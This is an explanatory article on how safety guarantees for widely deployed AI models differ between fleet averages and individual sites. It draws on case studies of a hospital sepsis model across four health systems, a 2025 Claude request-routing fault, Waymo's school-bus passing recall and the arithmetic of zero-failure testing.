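# Fleet-Level and Single-Site Safety Guarantees for Widely Deployed AI Models

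## What is a safety guarantee for a model that many operators use?

A safety guarantee for an AI model is an upper limit on how often the model causes a defined kind of harm, together with the evidence and assumptions behind that limit. A single number may be enough for a model that runs in one place. But most commercial models are used by many organisations at once, on different people and for different work, and a single failure rate combines all their results. A developer can therefore truthfully quote a low overall rate even when the rate at one hospital is much higher.

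An *operator* is an organisation, such as a hospital or a company, that deploys a model built by someone else. A *site* is one operator's deployment of the model, with its own users, data and settings. The *fleet* is all the sites that run the same model.

### How one model reaches many sites

Operators most commonly use large language models through an interface, where their software sends each request to the developer's servers and receives an answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark in its stock-market filing, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

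Hospitals more often get a model inside a licensed product. In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, according to a brief from the federal health-technology office, ASTP (2025). Eighty percent of hospitals used models from the vendor of their patient-record system, 52% used other firms' models and 50% used tools they had built themselves, with many using more than one of these sources (Becker's Hospital Review, *Are hospitals actually using AI?*). One vendor's model can therefore be used in many hospitals without any of them having chosen it separately.

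Third, operators can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and run the model on their own machines. The developer may then not know that a site exists, let alone how much traffic it has.

Vehicles are a slightly odd case because the developer often operates them itself. The natural "site" for them is a city. The robotaxi company Waymo had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

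A model's failure rate depends on where it is used as well as on the model itself, because nearly everything else differs between sites. Sites have different users and a different case mix, meaning the blend of easy and hard cases. Some operators write careful instructions for the model, while others write two lines. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and some connect it to tools that can send messages or change records. Human checks also vary, so a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist catches at one hospital may reach the patient at another. Testing is uneven too. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 82% of hospitals had checked predictive models for accuracy and 79% monitored them after launch, but ASTP notes that fewer did so for all or most of their models.

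### The parts of a guarantee

A limit such as "at most 0.1% failures" is a guarantee only if the developer also states what counts as a failure, what the percentage is of, which population it covers and with what weights, how confident they are, how long the limit holds, and on what assumptions.

The definition of the harmful event can change the answer by itself. An example is in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. Companies had been reporting incidents as small as a scraped undercarriage, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. By that stricter definition, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers, though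 the figures for individual cities ranged from 76% less in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

A guarantee also needs a unit, such as a request, a patient, an hour, or a mile. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of those units, and IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company published its driverless miles. The same model can also have very different failure rates in different units. If it fails on 0.1% of requests, independently each time, a patient whose care involves 20 requests has about a 2% chance of at least one failure.

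*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) shows a subtler version of the problem. It describes a filter designed to silence false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, with a guarantee that limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine. With the limit at 10%, the filter silenced 690 genuine alarms in the main test. These made up 6.8% of all silenced alarms, but 16% of the 4,323 genuine alarms. The guarantee doesn't cover the second percentage, which is probably the one a clinician would ask for.

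The period matters because an average over time can obscure a short stretch of frequent failures. If traffic is steady, a model that fails on 4% of uses for one week and on 0.02% for the other 51 has an average failure rate just under 0.1% for the year. To exclude such weeks, a developer can promise that the limit holds at every moment in the period. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical framework for monitoring AI risk, contains a guarantee of this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, total system risk stays below a set budget, plus an allowance for interactions between the system's components, at every one of the next T time steps.

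The assumptions are the easiest part of a guarantee to overlook. Syed and Yasaei assume that alarms are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. They explain that this is not quite true, because their 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings, and alarms within one recording share a patient and a device. The alarms therefore carry less information than the same number of unrelated alarms. In a fleet, the guarantee also depends on next month's uses resembling last month's, an assumption that an operator can break by rewriting its instructions.

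### Four targets, and one more average

Suppose the fleet has sites numbered 1 to K. Let p_k be the true failure rate at site k, the probability that one use there ends in the harmful event. Let n_k be the number of uses at site k in the period, and N the total across the fleet. The site's traffic share is w_k = n_k / N, and the shares add up to 1.

Waymo's mileage is a real example of these shares. Waymo reports 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, with 68.6 million in Phoenix, 53.5 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 37.9 million in Los Angeles and 10.7 million in Austin. The shares w_k are therefore about 0.40, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.06.

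A *fleet-average guarantee* limits the failure rate averaged over all uses, which is the sum of w_k p_k. Busy sites count for more, so a change in the failure rate in Phoenix moves Waymo's average over six times as much as the same change in Austin. A *per-site guarantee* limits the failure rate p_k at each named site. A *new-site guarantee* keeps p_new, the failure rate at an untested site drawn at random from the same population, under the limit with a stated probability. The *fleet total* is the expected number of harmful events across all sites in the period, which is the sum of n_k p_k, or N times the fleet average.

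Another measure is the *equal-site average*, (1/K) times the sum of p_k, which counts every site once regardless of its traffic. Suppose one site has 900 uses and fails on 0.05% of them, while another has 100 uses and fails on 0.55%. The fleet average is 0.1% and the equal-site average is 0.3%. *When Average Calibration Fails* (Shahid, 2026) shows that, in general, the fleet average minus the equal-site average equals the covariance between site size and site failure rate, divided by the mean site size. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) The two averages are equal when size and failure rate are uncorrelated across sites, and the fleet average is lower than the equal-site average when smaller sites tend to have higher failure rates.

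In Shahid's work with brain-tumour scans from 20 hospitals, a threshold set on all patients together missed its target at an average of eight hospitals. Shahid argues that the choice of weights implicitly determines whose safety the procedure protects. I see no way around that argument, because any average needs weights.

The running example is a fleet of 1,000 equally busy sites with a limit of 0.1% failures per use. Each site's weight w_k is then 0.001, so the equal-site average equals the fleet average. The fleet total also depends on volume, so assume each site handles 10,000 uses a year, for a total of 10 million.

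| Target | In symbols | What the developer would promise |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet average | sum of w_k p_k ≤ 0.001 | At most 1 use in 1,000 fails, counted over the whole fleet |
| Per site | p_k ≤ 0.001 for every k | At most 1 use in 1,000 fails at each of the 1,000 sites |
| New site | Pr(p_new ≤ 0.001) ≥ 0.95 | Site number 1,001 has at least a 95% chance of being within the limit |
| Fleet total | sum of n_k p_k ≤ 10,000 | No more than 10,000 expected failures a year, wherever they fall |

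If every site is within the limit, the fleet average must be too. But the average can be within the limit while some sites exceed it, because sites below the limit offset them. The new-site promise allows about one new site in twenty to exceed the limit, and nobody can tell in advance which one it will be. The fleet total depends on traffic as well as safety. If use doubles and every p_k stays the same, the expected harm doubles, and the developer breaks the fourth promise while keeping the first two.

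*Pooling* treats data from all sites as one sample. *Partial pooling* estimates each site's rate from a weighted mix of its own data and the fleet's. A site with 2 failures in 1,000 uses has an observed rate of 0.2%; if the fleet's rate is 0.1% and the two get equal weight, the estimate is 0.15%. The right weight for the site's own data depends on the *between-site variance*, which measures how much the sites' true rates differ, apart from sampling noise. Even if all 1,000 sites had a true rate of exactly 0.1% and averaged 10 failures a year, some would record 5 in a given year and others 15 because of sampling noise.

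### Calibration data, confidence and conformal prediction

Nobody observes p_k directly, so developers estimate it from *calibration data*, which are labelled cases kept out of training and used to set a threshold or check a rate. For the alarm filter, Syed and Yasaei had 1,661 calibration alarms in one of their two tests, each with an expert verdict of genuine or false. They used these alarms to choose how sure the model must be that an alarm is false before the filter silences it.

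The *confidence level* describes how often the method for calculating a limit produces a correct one. At 95% confidence, if the developer repeated the whole exercise with fresh calibration data each time, the calculated limit would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. Suppose a model handles 100 test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The result therefore supports "below 3%" at 95% confidence, but 100 cases are far too few to support "below 0.1%". This 95% differs from the 95% in the new-site promise, which reflects chance in which site is drawn and would remain even if the developer knew every existing site's rate exactly.

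*Conformal prediction* uses calibration data to replace a model's single answer with a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set. These sets contain the true answer at a chosen rate, and the method doesn't assume a form for the data's distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with an image classifier and about 500 calibration images. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means the classifier was badly wrong. For 90% coverage with exactly 500 images, the cutoff is the 451st lowest score. The prediction set for a new image includes every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. It may contain one label for an easy photograph of a fox squirrel and several for a blurred one.

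The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions among the old scores, so the chance that it lands in the first 451 is 451/501, a little over 90%. The argument holds even if the classifier is poor, although the lists will then be long and useless. It does require *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, so the new case could as well have been any of the old ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this is a weaker requirement than i.i.d. sampling.

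The 90% coverage is an average over both possible calibration sets and people. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases, the coverage a user actually gets typically lies between 88% and 92%. In their example of averaging over people, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B still meet the 90% guarantee.

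In a fleet, "group B" corresponds to the patients of a few small hospitals. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage over all patients, within groups of patients and within sites, and calibrating for one does not guarantee the others. An operator with enough labelled cases can run the procedure on its own data alone. For a site with no labelled cases, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives each calibration site equal total weight and treats whole sites as exchangeable. Its coverage probability also averages over the draw of the new site, so the guarantee is weaker than a limit on that site's own failure rate.

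### Statistical guarantees and contractual promises

A statistical guarantee is a conclusion from data that, if its assumptions hold, a procedure keeps the failure rate under a limit with a stated confidence. Unlike a seller's guarantee, it creates no obligation to anyone if the limit turns out to be wrong. Syed and Yasaei call a run "certified" when the calculated bound meets the limit on the calibration sample, and state that the word does not describe the risk observed later.

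A contractual promise by itself gives an operator a remedy, which can be valuable, but no evidence about its own p_k. A vendor can promise every operator a failure rate below 0.1% without testing anything, and pay a refund wherever the rate turns out higher. If refunds at 20 of the 1,000 sites cost less than fixing the model, the vendor may prefer to pay them. A contract can also include a statistical guarantee if it specifies the harmful event, the unit and the testing method, and ties a payment to the result. The operator still has to check which of the four targets the contract covers, because a refund based on the fleet average pays nothing to a site that has a bad year while the average stays within the limit.

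## How unsafe can one site be when the fleet average is low?

In a fleet of 1,000 equally busy sites, one site can fail on every use while the fleet average stays at 0.1%, provided the other 999 sites never fail. No real fleet looks like that, but the example shows that a fleet-average guarantee gives any one operator little assurance.

### The bound on a single site

Suppose a developer has shown that the fleet's average failure rate is at most a. A site with traffic share w and failure rate p adds w × p to that average. The other sites can't add a negative amount, so w × p is at most a, and p is at most a/w. No failure rate can exceed 100%, so the full bound is min(1, a/w).

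A fleet can reach this bound. If one site fails at the rate min(1, a/w) and the others never fail, the average is still no higher than a. A tighter limit for the site therefore requires evidence beyond the average, either about the site itself or about how much sites differ.

| Site's share of traffic | Highest failure rate a 0.1% average allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
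| 0.1% or less | 100% |

A limit on the fleet-wide rate protects small sites least. With Waymo's published mileage shares, it would cap the rate in Phoenix at 2.5 times the limit and the rate in Austin at about 16 times. Knowing that every site fails on at least 0.01% of uses barely helps, because the worst site in the 1,000-site fleet could still fail on 90% of its uses.

A less extreme fleet might have 990 sites that fail on 0.01% of uses and ten that fail on 5%. The average failure rate is 0.06%, which is within the 0.1% limit, but the ten bad sites fail at 50 times the limit. At 10,000 uses a year per site, each good site has one failure and each bad site has 500. The bad sites account for 5,000 of the fleet's 5,990 failures, but a developer who looks only at the average sees a failure rate 40% below the limit.

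The fleet average limits how many sites can have high failure rates. If all sites are equally busy and a fraction f of them have failure rates above t, the average a must be above f × t, so f can be at most a/t. With an average of 0.1%, at most 10% of sites can exceed 1%, and at most 2% can exceed 5%.

When some sites are busier than others, a/t limits the share of traffic at bad sites, but the share of sites that are bad can be much larger. Suppose 900 small sites together handle 1% of all uses and fail on 10% of them, while 100 large sites handle the rest and never fail. The fleet average is exactly at the 0.1% limit, but 90% of sites fail at 100 times that rate.

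The same bound applies to conformal prediction, where a failure is a prediction set that leaves out the true answer. *SAGE-CP* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) proves it for an image-labelling system that uses one model on easy images and consults further models on hard ones. If the system leaves out the true label for at most a share α of all images, it can still leave it out for up to α/π of the images on a route that a share π of all images take. Under a 90% guarantee for all images, a route that a quarter of them take is therefore guaranteed only 60% coverage, and a route that fewer than 10% take is guaranteed none.

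The measurements suggest that the bound matters in practice. Over ten image collections, a single threshold gave the intended 90.0% coverage on average. Coverage on the worse of the two routes averaged 62.3%, and on three collections it was between about 30% and 37%. Setting a separate threshold for each route raised the 62.3% to 88.7%, but it also lengthened the lists of possible labels from an average of 1.89 labels to 2.21.

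You et al. report a case even closer to the worst the bound allows. They predicted deaths in intensive care, where fewer than 11% of patients died. One combination of model and calibration method covered the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. With failures on 10.5% of all patients and a group that small, coverage within the group could have been as low as about 5%. The groups in these examples are patients and images rather than sites, but the arithmetic is the same however the groups are defined.

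### When small sites fail more often

For the fleet with 900 bad small sites, the equal-site average is 9%, against a fleet average of 0.1%. Shahid's formula for the gap between the two averages follows from the definition of covariance. Write n̄ for the mean number of uses per site and p̄ for the equal-site average. The covariance between site size and failure rate is the mean of their products minus the product of their means:

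Cov(n, p) = (1/K) × sum of n_k p_k − n̄ p̄

Now divide both sides by n̄. Since K × n̄ is the total number of uses N, the first term on the right becomes the sum of n_k p_k divided by N, which is the fleet average:

Cov(n, p) / n̄ = fleet average − equal-site average

For the earlier pair of sites, with 900 uses at a 0.05% failure rate and 100 uses at 0.55%, the mean number of uses per site is 500 and the covariance between uses and failure rate is −1. The gap is −1/500, or −0.2 percentage points, which matches the difference between the 0.1% average over uses and the 0.3% average over sites.

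A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The gap therefore equals the correlation between site size and failure rate, times the standard deviation of the failure rates, times the standard deviation of site sizes relative to their mean. All three have to be substantial for the gap to be large, so the two averages can agree even when some sites fail often. In the fleet with ten sites at 5%, all sites are equally busy, so both averages are 0.06% and comparing them gives no sign of the ten.

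### One sepsis model in four health systems

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how much sites differ, because researchers can compare a model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic Systems, a US vendor of patient-record software, supplies the model to its customers. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

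The study covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the systems on equal terms, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that flagged 60% of the visits with sepsis, which is a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the study | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
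| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis visits | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that the model flags | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged visits that do have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The last row is the positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is right.

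If Epic used a single threshold of 37 at every site, Emory would still catch 60% of its sepsis cases, but Michigan would catch a smaller share. At a threshold of 14, Michigan would catch 60% and the other three would catch more, with more false alarms than the table shows. A vendor could adjust the shared threshold until average sensitivity was 60%, and Michigan's patients would still be less likely to get a warning.

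The four systems had each fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, so a 14 in Michigan and a 37 at Emory come from slightly different models. This may explain some of the spread in thresholds. Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on how the model would perform without fine-tuning.

Case mix also explains part of the spread. Sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that a patient arrives with, and only 39% of Michigan's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% of Emory's. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right, also depends heavily on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth has the best AUROC and the fewest false alarms, yet its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients have sepsis. I calculate from the published figures that about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be right if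 sepsis were as common there as in Oregon.

A hospital's routines also affect how many sepsis cases the model can catch. In a patient's first hour, the model can't make accurate predictions without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. That removed 30% of sepsis visits in Michigan and 10% at Emory. To know how many of its sepsis patients will get a useful warning, an operator would have to count the excluded patients as missed, which makes Michigan's real sensitivity lower than the 60% in the study.

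The larger systems had lower false-alarm rates, so by the weighting identity, the rate over all visits without sepsis (about 7.6%) is lower than the equal-site average (about 9.8%). Michigan's rate of 17% is far above both.

Four health systems are a small sample, but older evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools. For each of the five tools with more than one study, I², the estimated share of variation between results beyond what sampling noise would produce, was at least 93%. I² doesn't measure the size of the differences, and even modest differences give a high I² when studies have tens of thousands of patients.

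In one study, version 1 of the sepsis model had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.72 across nine hospitals, so at the worst of them it did little better than guessing. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, all higher than at any hospital in the meta-analysis.

Epic's own results for its tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate average 0.80, close to the 0.79 average in independent studies. But results at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, so a hospital couldn't work out its own number even from an accurate average.

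Studies of the same model can get different results even at the same site. Patel and colleagues point to two evaluations of the sepsis model at the University of Michigan that both used a threshold of 6 but found positive predictive values of 12% and 8%. Something other than the hospital must have caused the difference, such as the study period or how each team defined and timed a case.

### Pooled results can pick the wrong method

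Developers also use averages to choose between methods, and the method with the better pooled result can be further from the target at every site. Suppose the target is 90% coverage at two equally large hospitals. Method A covers 80% of patients at one and 100% at the other. Method B covers 87% at both. Pooled over all patients, A meets the target exactly and B falls 3 points short. At each hospital, though, A is off by 10 points and B by only 3.

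You et al. show that this can happen to real methods, though their evidence for an outright reversal is weak. They used records from 82 hospitals to compare a single calibration threshold with separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. They measured error as the distance from 90% coverage in the worse of the two groups, first over all test patients together and then within each hospital.

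For predictions from logistic regression, the separate thresholds cut the pooled error by 2.1 percentage points but the within-hospital error by only 0.7. For a small neural network, the gain fell from 1.2 points pooled to less than 0.1 within hospitals. For a model built from decision trees, a pooled gain of 0.5 points became a loss of 0.2 within hospitals. That loss wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the tree model's pooled gain in the main test. This reversal may be due to sampling noise, but the paper also constructs example populations in which the ranking reverses without any.

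They trace the change to two causes. The first, which accounts for most of the shrinkage with logistic regression and the neural network, is the cancellation in the example above, where too little coverage at one hospital offsets too much at another. The second is weighting, which accounts for the reversal with the tree model. When researchers pool a group of patients across hospitals, the hospitals where that group is common count for more, so the pooled error moves towards the errors there. The size of this shift is again a covariance, between the group's share of a hospital's patients and the coverage error at that hospital.

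### A routing fault that reached some users far more than others

Sites that access a language model through an interface can differ in the service they receive, as well as in their users and instructions. This happened during a fault at Anthropic in August and September 2025, according to the company's account in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Those servers gave worse responses.

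At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The problem affected platforms very differently. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, the share of requests sent to the wrong server peaked at 0.18%, about a ninetieth of the overall peak. On Google's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, or four requests in a million. Among people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 30% had at least one message go to the wrong server. The 30% counts users and the other figures count requests, so they aren't directly comparable, but in August a company on Vertex AI was clearly less affected than one whose programmers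 used Claude Code.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 0.8% of all requests go wrong. If each request is routed independently, about a third of the users get a bad response, nearly all of them only once or twice. If routing is completely sticky, eight users get 50 bad responses each and the other 992 get none. The total is 400 bad responses out of 50,000 in both cases. The real fault was somewhere between the two.

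Anthropic said in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with more impact from August 29. That fairly describes the fleet over a month, but it would have been little use to an operator trying to work out whether its own users were affected.

Anthropic was slow to find the cause partly because its standard evaluations missed the degradation. Two other bugs overlapped with the routing fault, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. McAllister lists continuous quality checks on production systems among the remedies. Such checks would catch a fault like this sooner, but a check on overall quality could still miss one that affected four requests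 in a million, or only one small operator.

### What operators change themselves

Operators also make their own sites different when they write instructions or fine-tune a model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of one of its own products, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests afterwards found a 3% drop on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line four days after release.

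Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces that month's complaints to this and two other changes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the interface that operators build on, so users of the same model got different results depending on which product they used.

The 3% figure measures quality rather than harm, and Anthropic wrote the line, not an operator, so it is weak evidence of how much an operator's instructions could change the rate of dangerous failures. It does show that a sentence about length, which few people would consider a safety setting, can have an effect that the developer's own tests miss.

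Fine-tuning can narrow the differences in performance between sites as well as widen them. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 of the sepsis model and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, which was fine-tuned at each system. Performance improved at every system, and the spread fell by about half. We can't credit fine-tuning with all of the improvement, because Epic also changed the type of model and the data it uses. Fine-tuning also requires a lot of data. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for local fine-tuning, more than the Michigan hospital had in the four months of the study. A small rural hospital might need years to collect that many.

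### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Waymo's driverless cars have a good crash record overall, although IIHS found no advantage over human drivers in its small Austin sample. In Austin, the cars also repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long included a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was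 still out.

Waymo updated every affected vehicle between November 5 and November 17, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

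The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes one that happened eight weeks later, on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. When the report was published, the NTSB was still investigating this and the other Austin incidents.

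In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The whole fleet had the faulty software, so these incidents don't necessarily show that Austin was less safe than other sites. Austin may stand out partly because its school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles and its school district counted the incidents. The regulator's "most" is also limited evidence, because the original fault was on the road for about two months and the period since the update has lasted nearly a year. There could have been fewer incidents per month after the update and still more in total.

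But these violations don't appear in the crash record, however one averages it, because they caused no collisions. A fleet could have an excellent crash rate in every city and still regularly break this law in one of them. A lack of citations doesn't give Austin's parents a failure rate either. To calculate one, they would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in Austin and how many they passed.

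## How much evidence does a separate guarantee for every site need?

In the 1,000-site fleet, showing that every site fails on less than 0.1% of its uses takes at least 1,000 times as many tests as showing the same for the fleet average. Unless the developer assumes that sites resemble each other, a test at one site is evidence only about that site. A small site needs as many tests as a large one.

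### The zero-failure formula

The cheapest way to show a low failure rate is to run a set of tests with no failures at all. Suppose a site's true rate is p or higher. A single test then passes with probability at most 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability at most (1 − p)^n. The developer chooses an error probability d, such as 5% for 95% confidence, and runs enough tests to bring (1 − p)^n down to d. Taking logarithms gives

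n = ln(d) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. For p = 0.1% and d = 5%, n is 2,995. When p is small and d is 5%, the answer is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) propose this kind of test for software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. The software must flag every under-age person in a test set. If it does so for a set of 60 people, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. At the same confidence, 600 people would show a rate below 0.5%, and 1,500 people a rate below 0.2%. In their procedure, the tester sets the age threshold afterwards, just high enough to catch everyone, and they warn that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. The formula holds only if the developer fixes the model and its settings before the test.

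Nuclear engineers have needed larger numbers of tests. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 99% confidence in that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, and the formula gives 46,050. Engineers can generate such demands in a simulator, but a hospital would struggle to simulate its own patients.

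A safe site can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A site with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. Even at 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A developer can plan a test that allows some failures, but it needs about 4,740 cases to allow one and about 6,300 to allow two.

The tests also have to be independent. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied software that detects cars from laser scans. They tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still kept wrong detections under a limit in another, such as rain. At a 1% limit, the formula requires at least 299 independent units. One of their two datasets had 6,019 validation frames, but these came from only 150 recorded scenes, and frames half a second apart show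 the same cars from nearly the same position. Patel and Jung got a clear answer in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted frames, but in only five when they counted whole recordings, all at a 10% limit. Rain had only 24 scenes, too few for any limit they tried. An operator that counts requests rather than patients can overstate its evidence in the same way.

### The price of three claims

The table applies the formula to the 1,000-site fleet, with 0.1% as the limit and no failures in any test.

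| Claim | Tests per site | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet average is below the limit, with 95% confidence | about 3 | 2,995 |
| A given site is below the limit, with 95% confidence for each site | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |
| All the certified sites are below the limit, with 95% confidence in the whole list | 9,899 | 9,899,000 |

For a guarantee on the fleet average, the developer draws 2,995 uses at random from the whole fleet. The probability that a random use fails equals the fleet's average failure rate, however unevenly failures are spread across sites, so the formula applies directly. But the sample would include no uses from about 50 of the 1,000 sites.

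Spreading the tests evenly gives each site three, which is hardly better. A site that fails on 63% of its uses has a 5% chance of passing all three (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). Three passes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the site's failure rate is below about 63%.

The last claim in the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error probability among the 1,000 sites, so each site's test has an error probability of 0.005%. The correction makes each test 1,000 times stricter but only 3.3 times longer, because n depends on the logarithm of d. Most of the extra checking comes from testing the sites separately. Each site in this fleet has 10,000 uses a year, so someone would still have to check nearly every use for a year.

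A looser limit for individual sites requires far fewer tests. To show that every certified site has a failure rate below 5%, with 95% confidence in the whole list, a developer needs 194 tests without a failure at each site, or 194,000 in total. That would catch the sites with very high failure rates that a good average can hide, though a site with a failure rate 20 times the fleet's limit could still pass.

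### Sites that pass by luck

A site just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing a 95% test. If 900 of the 1,000 sites are just above the limit, about 45 of them will pass. Suppose the other 100 have a true rate of 0.05%, and about 22 of those pass. Two-thirds of the certificates would then be wrong, even though the developer ran every test correctly. A site at twice the limit would pass only about one time in 400, so most sites that pass wrongly are only slightly above the limit.

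Drug regulators call this the multiplicity problem. The US FDA's 2022 guidance on trials with several endpoints, or outcomes that could each show a benefit, gives an example. If each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests will show one is about 22%.

Whether a developer needs the correction depends on the claim. A vendor that publishes a list of certified hospitals, and wants 95% confidence that the list contains no mistakes, has to divide the error probability among the hospitals, but an operator that wants to know only about its own site doesn't. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that separate conclusions about individual hypotheses need no adjustment, even when they come from the same study. A hospital's 2,995 clean tests are equally good evidence about that hospital whether the vendor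 tested one site or 1,000.

A developer can also avoid the correction by certifying the whole fleet only if every site passes. If even one site is above the limit, that site has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the developer has at most a 5% chance of falsely certifying the fleet. The FDA applies the same reasoning to drugs that must succeed on every endpoint. It also warns that such trials often miss real benefits, since two independent tests that each have an 80% chance of success have only a 64% chance of both succeeding. With 1,000 sites, even if every site had a true rate of one failure in a million, the fleet would have only a 5% chance of getting through nearly three million tests without a failure.

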